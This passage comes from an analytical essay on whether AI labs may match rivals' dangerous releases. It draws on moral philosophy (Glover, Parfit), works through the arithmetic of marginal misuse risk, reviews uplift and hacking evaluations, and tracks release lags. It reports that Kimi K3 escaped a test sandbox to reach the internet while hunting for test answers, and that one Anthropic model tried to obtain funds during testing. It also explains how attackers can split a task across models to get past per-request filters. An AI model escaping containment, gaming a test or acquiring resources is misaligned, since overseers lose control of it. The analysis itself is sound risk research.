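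Another critic questioned Anthropic's premise that some developers are careful, others are careless, and it is bad for the careful ones to fall behind. The critic argued that a company is careful only because of what it does, so if it drops its limits to keep pace with a careless rival, it is no longer one of the careful developers.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers have argued about this excuse for decades, usually with weapons as the example. In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did such work, but expects someone equally able to take the job if he refuses. Two years earlier, Bernard Williams had described a similar chemist with a harder choice. The next candidate was keener on the work,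 so the chemist's refusal would probably speed up the weapons' development. A safety-focused lab that expects a careless rival to take its customers is in much the same position.

Glover thought the excuse was sometimes valid, but that people who used it tended to overlook two things. One was side effects. What a person does affects how others behave and what they come to regard as normal, and these effects can matter even when the act changes nothing directly.

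The other was very small harms. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bowl, and the villagers go hungry. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, yet the bowls end up just as empty. Glover answered that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable loss, each causes a hundredth of it, so a bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls has taken the equivalent of one villager's lunch.

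He divided only harms that come in degrees. Other harms happen all at once or not at all, just as a single vote makes no difference unless it decides the election. Those should be judged by the chance that one act will make the difference. AI releases can do both kinds of harm. Fraud probably grows gradually as more people get better tools, whereas one extra release might or might not be the one that reaches someone capable of starting a pandemic.

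Glover also discussed a principle that ignores consequences. In his Nobel lecture, the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person should take no part in lies, even if lies ruled the world, so that at least they did not come through him. Applied to AI, this is the purest form of the absolute rule. Its obvious weakness is that a person can avoid doing wrong himself while others suffer as a result, and Glover was unwilling to accept it in its strict form for that kind of reason. The principle is more persuasive when the one who refuses bears the loss, as when a lab gives up revenue by declining to sell a dangerous hacking tool.

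Arms exporters openly use the excuse that if they refuse to sell rifles, the buyer will get them from another country, and the only difference will be who is paid. To justify this claim, an exporter has to show that the other country really would sell, just as soon and on equally good terms, and that its own sale won't encourage further sales. Even then, it has shown only that selling does no harm. It still needs a reason to want the business, and profit is a poor one when the goods are for killing people. A safety-focused lab has a better reason if it really does spend the money on making AI safer, but it has the same interest as the exporter in believing that the customer would have gone elsewhere.

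### Two gunmen and a thousand torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a defence, neither would have done anything wrong, even though together they murdered him. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

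In another case, tiny harms add up as they did in Glover's. A thousand torturers each used to cause a different victim severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought they were all still acting wrongly.

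The gunmen resemble two labs that sell equally dangerous models, either of which would be enough for a terrorist. The torturers resemble a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Parfit argues that in both cases we should ask what the group does together as well as what each person adds. This is the strongest objection to a rule based only on marginal risk.

It doesn't follow that a lab must always refuse. Parfit said that such acts may be wrong. To exclude bystanders, he defined the group responsible as the smallest one such that the victim would have escaped harm if all its members had acted differently. The two gunmen are such a group, because the man would still have died if only one of them had held fire.

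### When someone else has already done it

Some of the objections are weaker against a lab that follows a rival, because the lab can point to what the rival has already done, while the scientist and the arms exporter rely on predictions of what somebody else would do.

A lab that justifies a release by predicting that a rival will soon sell the same capability may be wrong, and even if it is right, waiting can still help. In April 2026 Anthropic could have justified releasing Mythos Preview by saying that someone else would soon sell a similar model. That was nearly true, but by holding the model back, Anthropic still gave defenders several weeks to prepare before OpenAI sold a model about as good at finding software flaws, and longer before anyone sold one as good at exploiting them. Once a rival is selling a model with the same capability, holding back no longer gives defenders a head start.

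Predictions can also be self-fulfilling, as when two labs each release a model because they expect the other to. A lab that waits for its rival to release first can't set this off. Anthropic's exception of October 2024 covered a developer that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so the company could have lowered its safeguards based on a forecast alone. If it wanted an exception at all, it should have required the rival to have already passed the threshold.

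Another of Parfit's cases also supports a lab that follows its competitors. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y knows this and can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y should do it. Y also does not share responsibility for the harm. If X had not given the man poison, Y would have left him alone, so X alone is the smallest group whose different choice would have saved him.

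A lab is in Y's position only if it would have held its model back had the rival done so, its release makes nobody worse off, and the release does some real good. A lab that would have launched anyway, and cites the rival afterwards as a justification, is more like one of the gunmen. Outsiders can seldom tell the two kinds of lab apart. The best evidence that Anthropic was once the first kind is that it kept Claude off the market in 2022 until ChatGPT appeared. It has given no comparable evidence since it stopped following its rivals' releases.

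The analogy fails in one respect, because the poisoned man is certain to die, while a dangerous model on sale has usually not yet done most of its harm. The company selling it can tighten its filters or withdraw it, and a government can order it off the market, as the US used export controls to do for several weeks with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When a second company sells the same capability, a government has to stop both. The claim that someone else has already done it is completely true only of open weights, because nobody can recall them.

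Glover's point about beans applies whether the other bandits have already taken theirs or are about to. If a second release adds even a little harm, the lab has caused that harm. A second launch can still have side effects too, because rivals and customers can learn from it. Solzhenitsyn's principle also still applies, because it doesn't depend on what other people do.

The absolute rule is therefore hardest to defend when a lab wants to sell, with good safeguards, a capability that anyone can already download. Refusing then protects almost nobody, and apart from side effects, the main reason left is that the lab does not want to take part. That may be enough for a person, but it is harder to ask a company to lose its business for that reason, particularly if the business pays for useful research. The rule is much easier to defend when a single rival offers the capability and could still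 withdraw it, or when the lab is only predicting that a rival will release it.

### Stopping altogether

Some people think that a safety-focused lab that judges models by their own danger should not build frontier models at all. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in its 2023 policy. It distinguished the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing one, which someone might steal or which might escape during internal use, and it promised to pause for either. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. The case for stopping now also requires the claim that nobody yet knows how to build the next models safely.

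On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, published an appeal to the staff of these companies titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". These employees face the same choice as Glover's scientist. If one leaves, the company will probably hire a replacement, who may care less about safety. But that excuse for staying is weaker for a group than for one person, which fits Parfit's lesson about looking at what people do together. A company can replace one safety researcher in a week, but the departure of a hundred would be a serious loss and would show the public what the people closest to the work believed.

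A 2026 proposal called for Anthropic to halt work on capabilities for three months, put everyone on safety, let outsiders verify the halt, and ask the other labs to join. Its supporters pointed out that the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency had responded to the withholding of Mythos Preview by calling for a German AI safety institute, which the proposer had thought unlikely. They also noted that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had spoken of stopping if others did, and they doubted that anyone could overtake Anthropic by much in three months.

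Opponents answered that Mythos Preview posed a danger anyone could understand, and that Anthropic could address it by letting companies repair their software first. If Anthropic paused because of a general worry about losing control of AI, then resumed three months later with the worry unresolved, governments might conclude it had been exaggerating. They also thought the company could pause like this only once, and that doing so would work better later, when more researchers at other labs shared the concern.

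Karnofsky makes the best case against stopping alone. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause by the leader as an opportunity, so the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma in which each wishes it could trust the rest to stop. Those companies would use the pause to raise money and hire people, while Anthropic looked "deluded and over-alarmist". He adds that the leading lab is the one that can most credibly propose that everyone slow down. A lab that has stopped competing has little to offer the others in return for slowing down.

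This is a strong reply to the demand that Anthropic leave the field for good. If Anthropic left, its chips and many of its engineers would probably end up with competitors, and the models would arrive a little later from companies that had promised less. It is a weaker reply to the call for a short pause. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay its next big training run by at least six weeks without waiting for its competitors to agree, so its leaders evidently think that acting alone can be useful. The leading company can also keep proposing a mutual halt indefinitely without stopping, and if Anthropic always has more influence by staying in the race, its leaders will never find the right moment to stop.

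Karnofsky accepts that a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances. He wrote in February that he had a private document describing these circumstances and might adapt it for publication, but that he had very little confidence in turning them into a firm commitment. Anthropic could publish such a list without promising to obey it. Its staff and critics could then see when one of the circumstances had arisen and ask why the company was carrying on.

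## How much misuse and accident risk a second release adds

A lab that releases a capability that a competitor has already released can add harm in four ways. Its product may reach people the competitor's does not. Malicious users get a second set of safeguards to try to bypass. They can also divide a harmful project between the two systems. Finally, the new model may cause accidents even when nobody misuses it.

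The practice of measuring AI risk by what a release adds comes largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which 25 researchers published in February 2024, during a debate over open weights. They proposed that an analyst take six steps: identify the threat and who poses it, estimate how much of that harm already happens, list the existing defences, look for evidence of what the new model adds, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of these steps.

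The researchers mostly compared open models with closed ones and with older tools such as web search. A lab that releases second has to compare two models with similar capabilities, so the difference in risk is smaller and harder to measure. The researchers also excluded AI takeover scenarios and warned that their method could not account for unforeseen dangers.

### Two sets of safeguards

Suppose two companies sell models that could help with the same crime, and each company's safeguards stop 95% of attempts. With only one model on sale, 5% of attempts succeed. With both on sale, someone refused by one model can try the other, and fails only if both refuse. If the two sets of safeguards work independently, both refuse 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so 9.75% of attempts succeed. A second release with equally good safeguards therefore nearly doubles the number of successful attempts.

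Now suppose the rival is careless and stops only 10% of attempts. Then 90% succeed before the careful lab has released anything. After it releases its model, both refuse 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time, and the success rate rises to 90.5%. In general:

added success rate = share of attempts the rival stops × share the new lab lets through

| Rival stops | New lab stops | Success with the rival alone | Success with both | Added |
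|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 9.75% | 4.75 points |
| 95% | 95%, and both miss the same attempts | 5% | 5% | nothing |
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 0.5 points |
| Nothing | 95% | 100% | 100% | nothing |

Matching a competitor's release can add more misuse when the competitor has strong safeguards than when it has weak ones, because the second product can help people the competitor refuses. Most people would probably still feel more comfortable about a lab that followed the careful competitor. The overall danger is far greater when the competitor is careless, but a careful lab's release adds less to it because people can already misuse the competitor's product.

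The added risk depends heavily on how much the two sets of safeguards overlap. If they miss entirely different attempts, the success rate rises from 5% to 10%, and if they miss the same ones, it doesn't rise. Companies train their models in similar ways, and a trick that works on one often works on another, so the increase for two well-guarded models is probably between zero and 4.75 points, which is the increase if their failures are independent.

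The added misuse risk also depends on who is trying to misuse the models. A second model adds little for experts who can defeat either company's safeguards, or for novices who give up after one refusal. The people who gain most are probably those in between, who know a few tricks and keep trying. If the first company bans them, they can open an account with the second, which usually can't see what they tried elsewhere.

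A figure like 95% also assumes that the safeguards are switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the delay doesn't show that any of them misused a model. But a lab that estimates its added risk from its filters' test results will get the wrong answer if the filters don't run on some users' conversations.

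Finally, a percentage is not very informative until it is multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm each would do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. If the success rate of 100,000 attempted frauds rises by half a percentage point, there are 500 more victims. A rise of 4.75 points across 20 attempts a year to start an epidemic adds only about one success a year, but that would be much worse than the additional fraud.

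### Ordinary customers and malicious ones

A careful lab may argue that its release makes the world safer by taking customers from a careless rival. This is a good argument about harms to ordinary customers, such as bad medical advice, but a poor one about deliberate misuse.

Suppose 100 people want to use AI for fraud, and the careless rival stops ten of them. The careful lab launches and wins half of the rival's customers. If all 100 fraudsters look for whichever product will help them, they stay with the rival or try both, so the customers who switch are people who were never going to commit fraud. The expected number of fraudsters who succeed then rises from 90 to 90.5.

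Not every criminal looks for the model with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, even though they could have downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards. Some people evidently use a well-guarded product because it is better or because they already have it.

A second release can reduce misuse if it draws some fraudsters away from a less careful rival. Say 20 of the 100 fraudsters use whatever they already subscribe to, and ten of these switch to the careful lab along with other customers. About nine of those ten would have succeeded with the rival, but fewer than one will succeed with the careful lab. Even if the 80 who shop around succeed slightly more often than before, total successes fall from 90 to about 82.

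A careful lab may prevent a fair amount of casual crime by drawing users away from a rival, but only if its safeguards are better than the rival's. The benefit is probably smallest for the worst harms, because somebody planning a serious attack has a strong reason to look for the product with the weakest safeguards.

Anthropic's cases don't show how many of the criminals would have done just as well with another AI tool. The company measures uplift, meaning how much a tool improves what someone can do, by asking how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it, based on the speed, scale and depth of their operations. To work out what Claude added when ChatGPT and open models were already available, it would have to compare criminals who used Claude with criminals who used those tools instead.

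### New users and divided tasks

The toy example assumed that everyone could use both products. In practice, a rival's product may be too expensive for some people, work badly in their language, or be unavailable in their country. Suppose 20 of 100 would-be attackers can't use the rival's model for one of these reasons but can use the new lab's. If the new model's safeguards stop 95% of them, one more attack succeeds than would have without the second release, regardless of the rival's safeguards.

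Even open weights don't reach everybody. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so mainly well-resourced attackers can misuse them. A cheap app with the same abilities would reach many more people. Open models also vary greatly in how many people download them. According to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had about a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1, an earlier Chinese model, had at the same stage.

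A lab can't show that its release adds no risk just by pointing to a competing model that people could download. It would have to compare the products' prices, the languages and countries they serve, and how much work each leaves to the user. The added harm from these differences is relatively easy to control, because a company that hosts its model can choose where to sell it and whether to offer a free version.

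Tasks split between models are harder to deal with. An attack might involve solving a difficult programming problem and writing an openly malicious message. A well-guarded model might solve the programming problem, which looks innocent by itself, but refuse to write the message. A weak open model might write the message but fail at the programming. Someone using both could then carry out an attack that neither model would complete alone.

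Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that testing one model at a time may understate the danger for this reason. They cite an experiment in which open models working together outperformed a single model with extra training. The experiment was not about crime, but it shows that testing models separately can miss what they can do together.

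This weakens the reassuring result in the last row of the table. A careful lab's release adds no misuse risk beyond that of an unguarded rival's model only if the rival's model can already do everything the attacker needs. If the lab's model is better at even one difficult, innocent-looking step, it can add risk while refusing every request that looks harmful. Filters that examine one request at a time will struggle to catch this, because the lab never sees the rest of the attacker's project.

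### What uplift studies compare

Most uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet, so they don't directly measure how much risk a follower's release adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tasks were harder for novices than the researchers had expected, which left too few successes to compare. The researchers warned against treating the result as a worst case.

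*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people on computers instead of at the bench and found a much larger benefit from AI. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI can apparently help novices much more with the knowledge involved than with the lab work, so a high score on a written biology test is weak evidence that a model would help someone make a weapon.

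Neither trial can show what a second model adds, because neither included a third group with access to the best model already on sale. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing new models with both existing models and the web, but they don't want existing models to be the only baseline.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the rival's model and 6% succeed when they have the new one too. Researchers would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A normal-sized trial would almost certainly find no significant difference, and a company that wanted to launch could present this as evidence that its model added nothing. Raman and colleagues mention a better test, which checks whether the highest plausible uplift, not just the average, is below the limit. A small trial would usually fail that test, and the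 company would then have to admit that it didn't know whether the uplift was below the limit.

#### Testing one model against another

Models are easier to compare on hacking, because a model can try to attack a test system without human volunteers. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026) published comparisons of Kimi K3 with the best closed American models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking as of June.

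One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In another test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models already available to the public had completed it before.

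For people who can't get past OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters, the right comparison for Kimi K3 was GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking. Customers could already use American models that were much better still, but this doesn't show that the release added nothing, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

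The same results can support opposite conclusions about added risk, depending on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use various baselines, including human performance. A company that claims a release adds little risk should say which systems it compared, whether their safeguards were on, and which users it had in mind.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

With its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026, Moonshot tried to match its competitors' useful capabilities without matching the harmful ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. Moonshot was arguing from marginal risk and, unusually, changed the model to fit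 the argument.

The model kept up with its rivals at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws shows what the cuts achieved:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
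| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the training material on attacks doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the gain in hacking skill evidently came from that general training. A lab that matches its rivals at programming should therefore expect to match much of their hacking ability too, even if it doesn't want to.

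Moonshot achieved its goal on this test, because its model scored below DeepSeek's with the cuts and would have scored above it without them. The release could still have helped attackers, who can use both models and need only one to succeed. If Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only tasks that DeepSeek's model could also solve, it added nothing. If the two models failed independently, they would both fail on 14.3% × 19% = 2.7% of tasks, and an attacker with both could solve about 97%, up from 85.7% with DeepSeek's alone. Comparing the models' total scores can't show how much the second release added.

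Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's tests, though neither model could complete AISI's hardest simulated network. This result suggests less restraint than Moonshot's own test does. The tests measure different things, since exploiting a flaw is only one of many steps in attacking a network. But by AISI's measure, the release made a more capable model freely available than any before it, despite the cuts.

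Moonshot still deserves some credit. It gave up part of a capability that its competitors were offering, and published the results. A closed lab could do the same more easily. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open model on the missing material, whereas a company that hosts its model can refuse to train it on that material and can add filters.

### When the rival's product can be withdrawn

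The calculations so far assumed that the rival's product stays as it is. That is roughly true of open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning from AISI that their growing hacking capabilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The assumption may not hold for a model that the rival hosts.

The risk that the careful lab's product adds can change after launch even if the lab changes nothing. If the careless rival stops 10% of attempts, the careful lab's product adds half a percentage point on launch day. If a scandal six months later forces the rival to improve its safeguards until they stop 95%, the careful lab's product then adds 4.75 points. If a government instead orders the rival's model off the market, the careful lab becomes the only supplier, and the 5% of attempts that still succeed all use its product. In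 either case, an assessment on launch day would have understated the added risk about tenfold.

A closed follower can treat its assessment as temporary. If it justified weaker safeguards or an early launch by pointing to a rival, it can promise to tighten its safeguards when the rival does, and to withdraw the capability if the rival withdraws it. Keeping that promise would inconvenience customers, and the lab would have to keep watching its rivals after the launch. But the promise follows from the lab's own reasoning, because a release that is acceptable only because the harm is already happening is no longer acceptable once the harm would otherwise end.

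A lab that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them later. If it does so to match a closed rival, it makes permanent a risk that could have ended when the rival withdrew access, even if the two models have the same abilities and safeguards on the first day. Because small increases in risk from open releases accumulate permanently, Raman and colleagues warn against judging each release by comparison with earlier ones.

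The argument that a second release adds little risk because the capability is already available is strongest when the existing model is open and strong and the new one is closed and well guarded. Even then, it holds only if the new model doesn't reach new people or supply a step they were missing.

### Accidents and loss of control

All of this concerns people who use AI to do harm. The argument from availability is much weaker when the model itself causes the harm, and weakest for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it.

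A criminal who already has a working tool may have no use for another, so a second release may add little misuse risk. It still adds accident risk. If Anthropic releases an agent that can act on its own, that agent can fail, and so can OpenAI's similar agent, which is still running.

Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the other. Releasing the second raises the total risk from 1% to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%, almost doubling it. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, but the careless rival in the earlier example already let 90% of crimes succeed, so a second product could add little. Here, the rival's model leaves a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong, so nearly all of the second model's risk adds to the total. The availability argument works only when the harm is already close to certain, and the only people who think that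 about loss of control believe the technology should stop entirely.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly favors using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates, such as a model escaping its developer's control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts its calculations from the risk in a world where nobody uses language models, then adds what the models contribute. Cyberattacks have such a baseline because criminals hacked banks long before chatbots existed, but the paper notes that loss of control has none.

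Models from labs behind the frontier also misbehave. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that during hacking tests in Britain, Kimi K3 used a configuration mistake to escape its isolated test environment and reach the internet. Constantin adds that the model was looking for the answers to the test. It did no direct harm. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but that did not make it safe to leave unsupervised, and the existence of those stronger models did not prevent the escape.

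Careful labs have had accidents too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three security incidents involving its own models. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office asked the company which models and kinds of test the review had covered, and how one model had tried to obtain funds. Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, and a popular agent might do that many jobs in an hour. The rate in ordinary use could be lower or higher, since tests can be more provocative than customers' requests, and customers can do things that testers never thought of.

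Someone who defends following a competitor's release could reasonably reply that everyday accidents partly replace each other. If a customer asks one agent to tidy a folder of documents, no other agent can delete them by mistake while doing that job. Suppose the rival's agent ruins ten jobs in every 100,000 and the careful lab's ruins two. Every customer who switches is safer, and a second release can reduce total accidents as long as it doesn't create too much extra use. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a catastrophe. If a rival's model could cause a disaster by escaping, taking away half of its customers may not come close to halving the risk, because one copy might be enough.

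The other reply is that the two models may share their faults. Labs use similar methods, so the same circumstances might make both models fail. If they shared all their faults, the second model wouldn't raise the chance of a catastrophe at all, though two uncontrolled systems might be harder to stop than one. Some overlap seems likely, and it would bring the total risk below 1.99%. But a lab that relied on this would be arguing that its model is safe to release because it would fail in the same way as its rival's. It would need good evidence about how both models fail, which it can't get for a rival's closed model.

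Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. That may be true, but it compares two ways of releasing one model, while a follower has to decide whether to release another model at all.

Holding the model back from sale would remove only part of this risk, because the lab would probably still use it internally. Anthropic's three incidents came from test runs with no customers involved. A general release adds many copies of the model, with access to customers' email, files and company systems, doing jobs the lab did not choose. To judge the added risk, the lab has to study how its own model behaves with this access, and it can learn almost nothing about that from the rival's launch.

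## How fast rivals have matched each other, 2019 to 2026

Since 2023, the first rival has usually taken between seven weeks and a year to match a new capability. This delay matters because a lab that holds a capability back keeps it off the market only until someone else sells it. Restraint would achieve much more if rivals usually needed two years than if they needed two weeks, in which case the lab would lose sales for almost no benefit.

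### Eight capabilities and their followers

Each lag in this table is the time from when one lab put a capability on general sale to when another lab began selling something comparable. Public previews count as general sale if ordinary paying customers could use them, but access for chosen testers does not. Epoch AI's dataset of model releases has the same dates for GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

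A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Capability | First general release | Follower | Lag in days | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the level of GPT-4 | OpenAI, GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Google, Gemini Ultra, 8 February 2024 | 331 | |
| | | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | 356 | Followed |
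| Context window of 100,000 tokens | Anthropic, Claude 2, 11 July 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023 | 118 | Led |
| Context window of a million tokens | Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 9 April 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | 370 | |
| | | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4, 12 August 2025 | 490 | Followed |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI, o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek, R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 | |
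| | | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 165 | Followed |
| Operating a computer | Anthropic, computer use, 22 October 2024 | OpenAI, Operator, 23 January 2025 | 93 | Led |
| Web search in the chatbot | OpenAI, ChatGPT search, 31 October 2024 | Anthropic, Claude, 20 March 2025 | 140 | Followed |
| Research agent that writes reports | Google, Deep Research, 11 December 2024 | OpenAI, deep research, 2 February 2025 | 53 | |
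| | | Anthropic, Research, 15 April 2025 | 125 | Followed |
| Coding agent in the terminal | Anthropic, Claude Code, 24 February 2025 | OpenAI, Codex CLI, 16 April 2025 | 51 | Led |
| | | Google, Gemini CLI, 25 June 2025 | 121 | |

Anthropic was first to release three of the eight capabilities, and the first rival to match it took 51 to 118 days. Anthropic followed rivals on the other five, taking 125 to 490 days. Eight hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, and some of the long delays had little to do with difficulty. For example, Anthropic could have connected Claude to a search engine well before March 2025.

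The order of release doesn't suggest much caution either. Anthropic was first with the two products that let a model act on a user's computer, which are probably the riskiest in the table, and late with web search and support for very long documents.

Rivals matched the agent products fastest. A company that already has a strong model can build a research or coding tool around it in weeks, whereas Google and Anthropic had to train much better models to match GPT-4.

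### What a lag leaves out

The lag between two labs depends on which of their releases are compared, and the choice can change it severalfold. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gets the same number from test scores. But DeepSeek compared R1 with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released only 46 days earlier. DeepSeek had also put a weaker preview of R1 on its website in November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. Any of the three numbers is a fair measure of how far behind DeepSeek was.

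The same goes for Claude 3 Opus, which came 356 days after GPT-4 but only 119 days after GPT-4 Turbo. People disputed at the time how it compared with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude's web search came 140 days after ChatGPT search launched, and about 22 months after OpenAI began offering paying users a browsing mode in May 2023.

Previews also make it harder to tell which company released first. Anthropic first released Claude Code as a limited research preview, then made it generally available on 22 May 2025. Counting only from that date would make Anthropic the follower, because OpenAI had released Codex CLI 36 days earlier.

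A short lag also doesn't show that the first release caused the second. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. Epoch AI gives them nearly equal scores on its general index, 155.3 and 155.9. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's launch. Labs spend months training a model and read the same research, so lags of two or three months could easily be coincidental too.

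A lag is more useful as a measure of how long a lab could delay a capability by waiting. If Anthropic had not released computer use in October 2024 and OpenAI had still launched Operator in January 2025, customers would have got the capability 93 days later. If Anthropic's launch made OpenAI hurry, the delay would have been longer, so 93 days is closer to a minimum.

These dates are all for products on sale. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Such a lead is hard to measure. For example, Anthropic planned to use its Model 2 only internally, and according to Mowshowitz, that model was only about a month ahead of Anthropic's other models on an overall index. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

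### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, and said it would not publish the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. It published the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

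Two recent Brown University graduates rebuilt the model using the method OpenAI had described in a paper. They trained a copy of the same size with about $50,000 of donated cloud computing and published it on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. Anyone could therefore download a similar model for the last 75 days before OpenAI released its own in full.

OpenAI used the delay to study misuse. Outside researchers tested how credible readers found the model's text, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. When it published the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have helped, but GPT-2 was probably never very dangerous.

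OpenAI undermined the delay by announcing what was possible and roughly how to do it, so other people could catch up while the original stayed private.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic had a much stronger reason for restraint with Mythos Preview, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called a step up in a field already improving rapidly. Anthropic also gave rivals less to copy by describing what the model could do but not how to build it.

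Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, meaning that the best models would have reached its level around November if they had kept improving at the pace they had since early 2025. The 90% range for that estimate is wide, from 3 to 13 months. For GPT-5.5, the range is 1 to 5 months.

Rivals were quicker than that, at least on some measures:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | What became available |
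|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Mythos Preview, to selected organisations |
| 23 April | 16 | GPT-5.5, to any customer |
| 9 June | 63 | Claude Fable 5, to any customer, with hacking requests blocked |
| 26 June | 80 | GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies |
| 9 July | 93 | GPT-5.6, to any customer |
| 4 November | 211 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as open weights |

GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability almost immediately. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. Axios concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

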